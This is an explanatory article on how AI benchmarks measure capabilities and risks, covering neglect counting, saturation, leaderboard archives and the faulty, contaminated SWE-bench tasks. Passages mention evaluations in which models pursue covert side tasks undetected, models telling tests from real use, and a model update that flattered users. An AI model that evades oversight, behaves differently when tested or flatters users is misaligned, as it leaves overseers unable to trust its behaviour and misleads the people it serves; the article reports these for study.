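# What AI benchmarks measure, what they neglect, and whether neglected risks are noticed late

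## When is a capability neglected, and how is neglect counted?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. MMLU, one of the best known, is an exam across 57 academic and professional subjects, scored by the percentage of questions a system gets right. In SWE-bench, a system receives a bug report from a real software project and has to repair the code. Researchers have built thousands of benchmarks. AI companies publish their scores when they release a model, customers use the scores to compare models, and regulators have begun to treat them as evidence about safety.

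Programming and exam knowledge have many benchmarks, while some abilities that experts consider dangerous have few or none. This may be harmless, since not every capability needs many tests, but it may also mean that some risks become real before anyone with the power to act notices them. To find out, we need to define neglect and then count how often it occurs.

### Benchmarks, system cards and dangerous capabilities

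McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, start from an older definition of a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. They change the end of the definition, so that a benchmark is something people consult to make decisions. Under the new definition a test has to do more, because a hospital deciding whether to deploy a model needs the test to cover its intended uses, while a researcher comparing two training methods mostly needs the scores to rank them correctly.

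A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores on a benchmark, and a leaderboard archive stores those scores with their dates. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from cyberattack skills to the model's welfare. The developer decides which tests go into a card, so a collection of cards also records what developers thought was worth testing.

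Much of that card consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system could enable severe harm. Some look like ordinary benchmarks. In one, the model starts from 50 categories of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, and has to turn them into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. An inventory of benchmarks will miss other evaluations because they are not benchmarks. For example, specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert).

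A dangerous-capability evaluation is of little use if the model does badly because it lacked help. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means giving the model tools, more computing time, better instructions or extra training to find out what it can do at its best. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which turns the AI Act into concrete commitments for developers, requires signatories to do this with state-of-the-art methods. The help has to match both the resources of a likely misuser and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

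All of this concerns capability, which is what a system can do when someone sets it to the task and gives it suitable help. Propensity is what a system tends to do unasked, such as flattering users or inventing facts. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplies test questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of answering like an expert when one is not. Extra knowledge never hurts in an exam, but an adviser can be too timid or too reckless, and which of the two matters depends on the job. Each question therefore has a range on a scale from −3 to +3. A system whose propensity falls within that range should give the desired answer, and a system outside it should fail. The pattern of successes and failures across the questions places the system on the scale.

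*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that evaluation has mostly measured capabilities. Capability alone predicts behaviour imperfectly, since a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. The distinction between capability and propensity, or what a system tends to do, also affects how testers set up a test. A capability test should help the system as much as possible, while a propensity test is most informative when it examines the system as people will use it. For each test, Anthropic chose between two versions of its model, using Mythos 5.1 where the underlying abilities mattered and Fable 5.1 where the general user's experience did.

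### Five kinds of neglect

A capability may have no test at all, but researchers can show this only for the benchmarks they search. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities that the EU's Code lists, and found none on whether a model can evade human oversight or copy itself. By 2026 at the latest, tests of evading oversight existed outside those six benchmarks. Anthropic reports results from two of them, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, where a model tries to complete covert side tasks without detection.

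In other cases a test exists but has very few questions. Prandi and colleagues found 31 questions on offensive hacking and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a model gets about half of the 17 questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 24 percentage points in either direction, wide enough to hide the difference between a mediocre model and a good one.

A test can also have plenty of items and fail to measure what it is meant to measure. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built an evaluation of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening and then assemble into a dangerous virus. Anthropic reported the result in September 2026 but intends to drop the test, because a high score may not mean that the design would work in a laboratory. The automatic grading can reject sound approaches and pass designs that would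 not produce a functioning virus. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release even if a well-built test for it exists.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only if the leading models' scores are statistically alike and near the benchmark's ceiling, which the researchers infer from the highest scores so far. If the scores bunch together well below any ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. Anthropic retired CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities, from its card because it was saturated. Saturation is not always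 a loss, since Akhtar and colleagues note that if the test was valid, the task can be considered solved. That is little reassurance when the capability is dangerous, because "solved" means the model has the skill, and the score will not show what the next model adds.

One test can have several of these problems at once. On Anthropic's test of a model's ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

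Sometimes nobody tests for a risk before release, whether or not the research literature contains a suitable test. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were working on related matters such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. The evaluations the company did run generally looked good. Finding a gap like this requires looking at which tests developers run, because a survey of published benchmarks cannot show it.

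### The counting procedure

Measurement attention is the share of testing effort that goes to a capability or risk. Measuring it means choosing a corpus of tests, a unit to count, a taxonomy, a classifier to sort the tests into it, and a reference distribution to compare the result with, and each of these choices can change the result.

The choice of which benchmarks to include affects how much neglect a study finds. Prandi and colleagues listed 23 benchmarks from the public documentation of five large developers, kept five whose questions might bear on the Code's categories, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. They deliberately excluded the coding and mathematics tests, as well as a SecureBio test that, by their own list, both OpenAI and Anthropic used. Including that test would presumably have raised the number of questions on biological and similar threats above 17. A popularity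 threshold can also exclude relevant tests. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 developer documents and, from that list, kept only those that appeared in at least five documents. This makes sense for a study of how benchmarks age, because ageing shows only in benchmarks with a long run of scores, but in a study of neglect it would remove the rarely used tests, which are the ones of most interest.

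Neglect is usually measured by counting questions, whole benchmarks or reported results. Large benchmarks dominate a count of questions, so Prandi and colleagues also report a normalised figure, which averages each category's share of questions across the six benchmarks. One category, the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, has 0.95% of questions by the raw count and 12.35% by the average. All of that 12.35% comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where 1,852 of 2,500 questions were assigned to the category, which shows how an average can make one unusual benchmark look like a general priority.

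A taxonomy is a list of categories, which need not correspond to anything inside a model. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a 2026 paper on testing models for particular applications, calls its own taxonomy "a bookkeeping device" and takes no position on how a model's abilities are organised internally. But the choice of taxonomy affects how much appears neglected. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act step by step in a browser or other software) by two lists that they built from a US government database of occupations. The same tasks covered 56.5% of the job domains and 85.4% of the skills. A task that belongs to one narrow occupation will usually call on several general skills, so the skills list fills up faster. Coverage also depends on how finely a list is divided. The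 two percentages are consistent with 13 of 23 job domains and 35 of 41 skills, and a list of several hundred separate occupations would almost certainly have shown lower coverage.

The classifier assigns each item to categories. Because there can be hundreds of thousands of questions, it is now usually a language model, which researchers check against human labels. In Prandi and colleagues' study, experts and three models labelled the same 597 questions. The best model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 90 tasks and report about 90% agreement between human annotators and the model.

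Such checks are reassuring about common categories but nearly worthless for rare ones. If 31 of 194,955 questions concern hacking, a representative sample of 597 will contain about 0.1 hacking questions on average, so the model's ability to recognise them has hardly been tested. Researchers studying neglect look for their findings in these rare categories.

Agreement between human and model labels also doesn't show that a category is well defined. Of the more than 100,000 questions under "tendency to hallucinate", 88,648 came from MMLU, on the reasoning that a wrong answer to a factual question is a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues concede that this mixes up not knowing with making things up, but humans and models who follow the same convention will still agree on the labels. In Humanity's Last Exam, exactly the same number of questions, 1,852, fall under harmful use and under hallucination,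 which suggests that the classifier attached both labels to the same questions in bulk.

Automated methods can also search for gaps in a benchmark. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) reports that compilation and computer security are among the most under-represented concepts in SWE-bench. A manual check supports this, since none of the twelve software projects used in the benchmark is a compiler or a security tool.

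The last choice is the reference distribution, which sets how much attention each capability ought to get. Wang and colleagues use the number of people employed in each kind of work and, as an alternative, that number multiplied by the typical salary. Other candidates are what people use AI for, recorded incidents, and official lists of dangerous capabilities. These lists don't weight their categories, so anyone who compares attention with a list has to choose the weights, and choosing equal weights is also a judgement. Coverage doesn't have to be even. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) calls for coverage that is explicit and suits the purpose of the evaluation, so a coding benchmark can leave out medicine as long as it isn't taken for a test of everything.

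With these choices made, three figures follow:

- attention share = units that concern the capability ÷ all units in the corpus
- coverage = categories with at least one unit ÷ all categories in the taxonomy
- over-representation ratio = attention share ÷ reference share

A ratio of 1 means a category's attention share equals its reference share, and a ratio of 0.1 means it is a tenth of its reference share. The coverage gap is the attention share minus the reference share. Coverage alone can overstate attention, because it counts a category with one question the same as one with fifty thousand. Shares need not add up to 100%, because one question can carry several labels.

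### An invented example

Suppose a corpus holds three benchmarks: a general exam of 9,900 questions, a bias test of 900 questions and a hacking test of 40 tasks. Developers have reported results from the exam in 45 system cards, from the bias test in 20 and from the hacking test in 5.

| Benchmark | Items | Share of items | Share of benchmarks | Cards that report it | Share of reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
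| Exam | 9,900 | 91.3% | 33.3% | 45 | 64.3% |
| Bias test | 900 | 8.3% | 33.3% | 20 | 28.6% |
| Hacking test | 40 | 0.37% | 33.3% | 5 | 7.1% |

Hacking gets 0.37% of the questions, 33% of the benchmarks and 7% of the reported results. Suppose a panel of experts has decided it deserves 10% of all attention. Its over-representation ratio is then 0.04 by questions, 3.3 by benchmarks and 0.7 by reported results, so with the same three benchmarks, hacking can look severely neglected, heavily over-represented or slightly under-represented. Coverage is 60% whichever unit is used, if the taxonomy has five categories (general knowledge, bias, hacking, biological weapons and self-copying).

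All three shares are correct. The share of items is the right figure for someone who pools all the questions into one score, because hacking will then have almost no influence on the total. But it is a poor measure of effort, since a model may take seconds on an exam question and hours on a hacking task, and a single task can yield many measurements. Forty hacking tasks can therefore be a substantial test. ExploitBench, one of the hacking benchmarks in Anthropic's card, has only 41 vulnerabilities, but it scores progress on each against 16 milestones, and the company ran the model on them 410 times.

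The share of benchmarks that cover a subject is a rough measure of supply, meaning whether anyone has thought the subject worth testing. It doesn't account for a benchmark's size or whether anyone uses it, so a field with ten abandoned benchmarks will look well covered.

The share of reported results comes closest to measuring what developers check before release. If the archive holds 50 cards, 45 models were released without a published hacking result. Some of those developers may have run the test without publishing the result, and some of the models may have been too weak to need it. Anthropic, for instance, says it may skip its most laborious trials for models that do not push the frontier. The reported share is therefore a lower bound on use, though it is often the only figure available to outsiders.

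Counting can reveal missing tests, token tests and, with system cards, tests that developers leave out. But every number in the table would stay the same if the hacking test were invalid or saturated, so finding those problems requires examining the tests and their scores.

### Weighting a gap by risk

Two capabilities can have the same over-representation ratio when neglect of one would be a nuisance and neglect of the other a catastrophe. One simple scheme for deciding which benchmarks the world most needs brings risk into the sum. It starts from a table of AI hazards from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), which gives each hazard a rough probability and a severity in points for a middling case. Probability times severity is the expected severity. The scheme then grades the existing tests for each hazard from 0 to 10 and multiplies by how far they fall short:

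need for a new benchmark = probability × severity × (10 − grade of existing tests)

Misinformation has a probability of 85% and a severity of 20, so its expected severity is 17, but its need is only 34 because existing tests have a grade of 8. Gradual loss of human control over decisions has a probability of 60% and a severity of 50. Its expected severity of 30 is the highest among the hazards in the published summary, and existing tests have a grade of 7, so its need is 90. Online echo chambers have the highest need, at 225, because their expected severity is 22.5 and no test for them exists.

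One grade could change the ranking. The 7 for loss of control rests mainly on a single Anthropic paper about whether models can sabotage human oversight. A harsher judge who gave it a 2 would get a need of 240 and rank loss of control first. A judge could plausibly be that harsh, since Prandi and colleagues found no questions on evading oversight in the six benchmarks they examined.

The severity points have no natural unit either, and using a middling case leaves out the extreme outcomes that worry people most about some of these hazards. Because each hazard is treated separately, the table also cannot show that a sudden acceleration of AI research would raise the probability of nearly every other hazard in it. Finally, a large shortfall does not imply that a benchmark would help. The concentration of power in a few AI companies has a need of 130 because existing tests are graded at 0, even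 though it is marked "unassessable".

Scores like these rest on expert judgement, and there is some evidence about how far experts agree. McGregor and colleagues also multiply severity by likelihood, but to score the risk that a benchmark misleads the people who rely on it. They listed 57 ways this can happen and 196 countermeasures. Five of the co-authors then judged separately which countermeasures BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, had in place. They were unanimous on 117 of the 196, with a kappa of 0.53, which is usually labelled moderate agreement. Those were yes-or-no questions about one well-documented benchmark. The probability that people gradually lose control of their own institutions is far harder to judge, and two careful panels could easily rank the same hazards differently. Publishing the three factors alongside their product would let readers who dispute one of them recalculate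 the score.

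## What do leaderboard archives show about the life of benchmarks?

Dated records of results can show whether anyone still uses a benchmark and whether its scores still separate a good system from a better one. Until July 2025, the largest collection of such records was Papers With Code, a free website run by Meta. It linked machine-learning papers to their code and kept tables of the best scores on each benchmark. Anyone could add a public result, and software searched new papers for further uses of the benchmarks' datasets.

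### How scores rise and benchmarks fall out of use

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses this archive to trace the history of benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. It covers 3,765 benchmarks across 947 tasks. A task is a type of problem, such as question answering or image classification, and can have many benchmarks. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. For 364 tasks (38%), no benchmark had results from that many dates, so the archive contains almost no information about progress on them.

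To study the shape of progress, the researchers needed benchmarks with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. Only 654 qualified, about 17% of the total. Some reported more than one metric, which gave 1,079 curves, and a neural network sorted these by shape. In 460 curves (43%), the record rose fairly steadily. In 378 (35%), it came close to its final level early and then barely moved. In the other 241 (22%), it stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

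A plateau can mean that the technology has stopped improving, that researchers have lost interest, or that no higher score is possible, and the curve looks the same in all three cases. The late jumps are a reason not to drop a test just because its scores have stalled, since anyone who stopped testing one of those 241 during its flat years would have missed the later improvement.

Benchmarks use different metrics, so Ott and colleagues needed a common scale for the size of each step. They divided each new record's gain by the total gain so far:

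relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (latest record − first result)

If the records on a benchmark are 60, 75 and 80, the total gain is 20 points, so the first step is worth 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 and the second 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. The steps always add up to 1, however small the total gain. Records of 60.0, 60.3 and 60.4 would also give 0.75 and 0.25. The measure therefore shows when progress came but not how much there was. A new record also changes the values of earlier steps. If a later system scores 100 on the first benchmark, the two earlier steps shrink to 0.375 and 0.125.

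By this measure, large gains in language tasks clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, while gains in vision tasks followed no simple pattern. The researchers concluded that progress on benchmarks is generally hard to predict.

They also put every benchmark into one of four classes for each year:

- new, if its first result appeared that year
- setting records, if at least one result beat the previous best
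- no new record, which includes years without any results
- disbanded, if no results appeared from that year onwards

The number of language benchmarks grew fastest between 2015 and 2018, especially in question answering, information extraction, text classification and summarisation. By 2020 researchers were creating fewer, and most of the new ones were on inference and reasoning. The number of benchmarks with any new results peaked that year at 432 in language and 1,100 in vision. From 2019 many language benchmarks had no new records or no results at all. These were not concentrated in any one type of task, so researchers do not seem to have been abandoning particular subjects at that time.

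The "disbanded" class was largest in 2021, but it may overstate how many benchmarks were abandoned. The data end in mid-2022, so a benchmark that had gone only a year or so without a new paper would look abandoned. Some benchmarks may also still be in use even though the archive shows no new results for them.

### A few datasets attract most of the papers

Papers concentrate on a small share of the datasets in the archive. As many papers used the most popular 10% of language datasets as used the other 90%. In vision, the top 5% matched the rest. To compare datasets of similar age, Ott and colleagues repeated the analysis using only those with first results in 2018. Among these, the top 22% in language and 21% in vision matched the rest, so age explains some of the concentration but far from all of it.

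Downloads show a similar imbalance. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and found that downloads follow a power law, in which a few datasets account for most of the total. The same pattern held within individual types of task, so the imbalance probably doesn't result from how Papers With Code collected its entries.

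In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) asked whether dataset use was becoming more concentrated. For each of 133 tasks, they calculated a Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, would have that coefficient after their small-sample correction. Adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language research, where its direction depended on how they set up the statistical model.

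Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks even though they had datasets made for their own. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that task, but 57.8% of the papers used borrowed ones. Few people adopted new tests, partly because a score on a familiar benchmark is easier to publish. Image generation was an extreme case, with only 7.49% of papers evaluating their systems on a dataset designed for the purpose. Koch and colleagues note that borrowing is not always a mistake, since some borrowers add new labels that make the data suitable.

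Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses in this part of the study. Research on face recognition, which police forces use, relied heavily on eight datasets. Two of these have since been retracted, one of them (MS-Celeb-1M) because of serious ethical violations.

Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets (a median of 14 papers each) with 20 unpopular ones (a median of 2). Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Popular datasets also served more tasks (a median of two, compared with one) and more often combined several smaller benchmarks. Being part of a competition made no clear difference.

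Forty datasets are a small sample for testing seven attributes. After a strict correction for running that many tests, the result on leaderboards would remain statistically significant, but the results on leading institutions and combined benchmarks would not. A dataset's popularity may also have increased its number of tasks, because the researchers counted uses that its creators had never planned.

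The most widely used datasets change over time. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) surveyed papers at 22 conferences from 2020 to 2025. It found that the use of ImageNet, the classic image-recognition dataset, peaked in 2022, and that datasets for advanced reasoning then grew very rapidly.

### What the archive missed, and what is left of it

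Ott and colleagues checked how complete their source, Papers With Code, was. They picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them, and read a sample of 365 of the citing papers. Fourteen contained record scores, which suggests there were about 291 such papers in the whole set. Papers With Code had captured 95, or roughly a third. Because this estimate depends on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be between a fifth and a half.

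This may not matter much for general trends, since Koch and colleagues found that the missing papers tended to have little impact. It matters more when looking for neglected capabilities, because a test that hardly anyone uses will probably appear in such a paper. So a capability's absence from the archive is weak evidence that researchers have neglected it.

We also can't learn from an archive which tests ought to exist. Ott and colleagues cite their earlier work in medicine, in which they compared the available datasets with the help clinicians said they wanted from AI. They found no benchmarks for documentation or administrative work, which were among the most urgent needs.

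Papers With Code closed on July 24 or 25, 2025, according to *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, a page on CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to replace it. The page lists the live leaderboards and the old API among the losses. The data survive in the *paperswithcode Archive* on Hugging Face, which holds 576,000 paper abstracts, 300,000 links between papers and code, 15,000 datasets and about 2,250 evaluation tables.

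*Browse State-of-the-Art* on Papers With Code 2, a community site built from those files, lists 40,176 benchmarks across 2,101 tasks. Coursera, citing a blog post by one of the original site's creators, gives 1,500 leaderboards and over 1,000 tasks. Some of the difference must come from when people counted, and some from whether they counted each table, each dataset or each variant of a dataset as one benchmark.

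The community site sorts its tasks into 16 areas. Computer vision is the largest by number of tasks, with 731 tasks and 13,818 benchmarks. Language processing has 390 tasks and medicine 177. There is no area for safety or misuse. The nearest is "Adversarial", which in machine learning usually refers to inputs crafted to make a system fail. Some safety tasks may sit under language or "Miscellaneous", but counting them would mean going through the 2,101 tasks one by one. The area labels are little help, since "Computer Code" includes motion synthesis, with 55 benchmarks, as well as program repair, with 5.

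Hugging Face has since rebuilt part of the service. Its guide *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes machine-readable leaderboards attached to official benchmark datasets. Each entry gives a model, its rank and score, the source of the result, and whether anyone has verified it independently. A combined file covers several benchmarks. The entries do not include result dates, so a researcher who wants to draw progress curves like those of Ott and colleagues has to look up each model's release date separately.

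Niels Rogge of Hugging Face's open-source team is working on a fuller revival, using AI agents to read papers and compile the leaderboards. For now, Rogge checks the results by himself and has covered only high-impact papers known to contain records. This is a sensible start, but it will repeat the old archive's weakness because little-used tests will be added last.

### How common is saturation?

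Ott and colleagues described plateaus but gave no numerical test for them. Akhtar and colleagues supplied one and applied it to 60 text-based benchmarks. They took most of these benchmarks from developers' reports and added others to fill out categories such as multilingual benchmarks.

Their index compares the best model with the fifth best. If the gap between the two is small compared with the random error in their scores, the benchmark no longer separates them. With scores s₁ and s₅ written as fractions and n questions in the test, the calculation is:

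- expected error E = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]
- gap ratio R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ E
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The expected error is 3.4 percentage points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 0.9 or more very high.

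| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 that reached 0.9. Nearly half therefore count as saturated, but this result depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not get tiny errors and automatically look unsaturated. Dividing by n instead lowers the expected error for MATH-500 to 0.7 points and its index from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low. When the researchers made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking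 from most to least saturated changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92, so it is safer to use the index to compare benchmarks than to count saturated ones.

The index also omits the ceiling, although the paper's definition of saturation includes it. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its leading models scored only about 79%, so it has probably stagnated rather than saturated.

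Age has a modest effect on saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant, although age was among the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The true effect may be larger, because the study included only benchmarks with fairly recent results, which probably excluded old ones that people had given up on.

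The other consistent predictor was the number of questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the formula works, since more questions mean a smaller expected error. If MATH-500 had 5,000 problems and every model kept the same score, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.76. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, but this result is not independent evidence that they stay useful for longer.

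Many benchmark designers keep their questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Akhtar and colleagues found no systematic benefit from this after accounting for the benchmarks' age. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, though, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also found that benchmarks with expert-written questions were less saturated than others of similar age.

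The sample provides little evidence about safety benchmarks because only one of the 60, AIR-Bench, is a general safety benchmark. It draws its risk categories from regulations and company policies. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is a related case.

### SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows in more detail how a test can lose its value. The original SWE-bench, built from bug reports in real software projects, contained tasks that were unclear or impossible. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three people checking each one, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed. The company had a safety reason for the work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks independently was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in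 its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard item in announcements of new models. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out what was limiting further gains, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5%, the automatic tests enforced details that the task did not require. One test rejected any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

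That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all unsolvable, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score at most 84%, so the leading models were already close to the limit. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 benchmark tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The company then used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model needed only a task's identification number. The software projects are public, so the answers had probably been in the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended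 a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

That recommendation lasted about five months. Leading models' scores on the successor's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit then found many of the same faults. Automated checks with human supervision marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, while others passed incomplete solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' change histories.

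Keeping questions private protects a benchmark against memorisation, but not against the other ways it can stop being informative. Leaked answers clearly damaged SWE-bench Verified, yet a private copy would have had the same faulty tests, and its scores would still have stalled somewhere below 100%. The damage from leaks is therefore consistent with the finding that private questions do not prevent saturation.

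### When a test has no successor

Coding can still be measured after a benchmark fails because so many people want to measure it. When SWE-bench Verified failed, there was a replacement to recommend, and when the replacement failed, other coding tests remained. A capability with only one test stops being measured once that test can no longer distinguish the leading models, even though the test remains in every archive and still counts towards coverage.

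In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated. As a rough estimate, if each benchmark has that chance of being saturated, independently of the others, a capability with one benchmark has a 48% chance of having no working test. The chance falls to 23% with two benchmarks and under 3% with five.

Five similar benchmarks offer less protection than these figures suggest, because the figures assume the benchmarks are independent, and a model that masters a skill will tend to do well on every test of it. The rate for rarely used tests may also differ from 48%. Developers have less reason to train their models towards an obscure benchmark, which should keep it informative for longer, but there are also fewer people to find its faults or write a harder version. Tests of dangerous capabilities also saturate, as happened with a hacking benchmark that Anthropic retired.

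Researchers surveying what benchmarks neglect can allow for this by counting coverage twice, first with every published benchmark and then with only those that have recent results and still show differences between the leading models. Testing has lapsed in the categories that appear only in the first count.

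## How well do benchmarks match the work AI is given?

Companies sell AI agents for office work, so one way to judge agent benchmarks is to compare them with the jobs people do. Wang and colleagues compared 43 benchmarks with jobs in the US labour market. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, including repairing software, planning trips, shopping online and updating customer records.

### Matching benchmark tasks to jobs

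The study included a benchmark if the system had to work step by step in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some of the tasks resembled real work. This excluded exams like MMLU. Many fields with few agent tasks already have good single-step tests, so a field that agent benchmarks neglect may still be well covered by other AI tests.

The two lists came from O\*NET, the US government's database of 1,016 occupations. One has 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which divide into occupations and then into specific duties. The other has 41 skills, grouped under information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output. GPT-5 read each benchmark task alongside these lists and named every category that applied. Checking how a company has categorised its expenses, for example, falls under two job families, "business and financial operations"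 and "office and administrative support". The model found a valid job category for 91.2% of tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%.

Labelling all 72,342 tasks would have been expensive, and many were nearly identical. For the larger benchmarks, the researchers therefore drew tasks five at a time and stopped when new batches added hardly any new categories. This left 10,288 tasks. Sampling also kept ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop from dominating the results, since they contain 68% of the original tasks but only 14% of the sample. When the researchers reshuffled the sampled tasks 500 times, the stopping point hardly changed.

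People then checked the model's labels. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, with about 91% agreement on jobs and 89% on skills. The appendix describes a larger check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of job labels and 93% of skill labels. The two descriptions don't match, but both suggest that the labels are mostly accurate.

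The few disagreements matter because some of them concern the study's main finding. For example, the task "Build a music recommendation system" could belong under media because of its subject, or under computing because it requires programming. Most such cases came from two benchmarks, GAIA and ColBench, and ColBench is the largest in the sample.

### Too much computing, too little management

The chart reproduced in The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* lists 8,622 examples under computer and mathematical work, or 45% of the 19,179 examples the paper reports. The sample has only 10,288 tasks, so these examples are almost certainly labels, with nearly two per task. If a task can count only once in each field, about 84% of the sampled tasks involve some computer or mathematical work.

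Wang and colleagues put computing's share of US employment at 7.6%, which gives an over-representation ratio of 5.9. The true ratio is probably more than twice as high, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) puts the share at 3.4%. The Bureau gave the same figure for May 2024, the year of the study's data. The study's chart also supports 3.4%. It shows 5.2 million computing workers and 18.2 million office and administrative support workers, who made up 11.8% of employment in 2024. Total employment was therefore about 154 million, and 5.2 million is 3.4% of that. The 7.6% may be a share of digital work only, although the paper describes it as a share of total employment.

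| Field | Share of benchmark labels | Share of employment, May 2025 | Over-representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45.0% | 3.4% | 13 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.2% | 0.2 |

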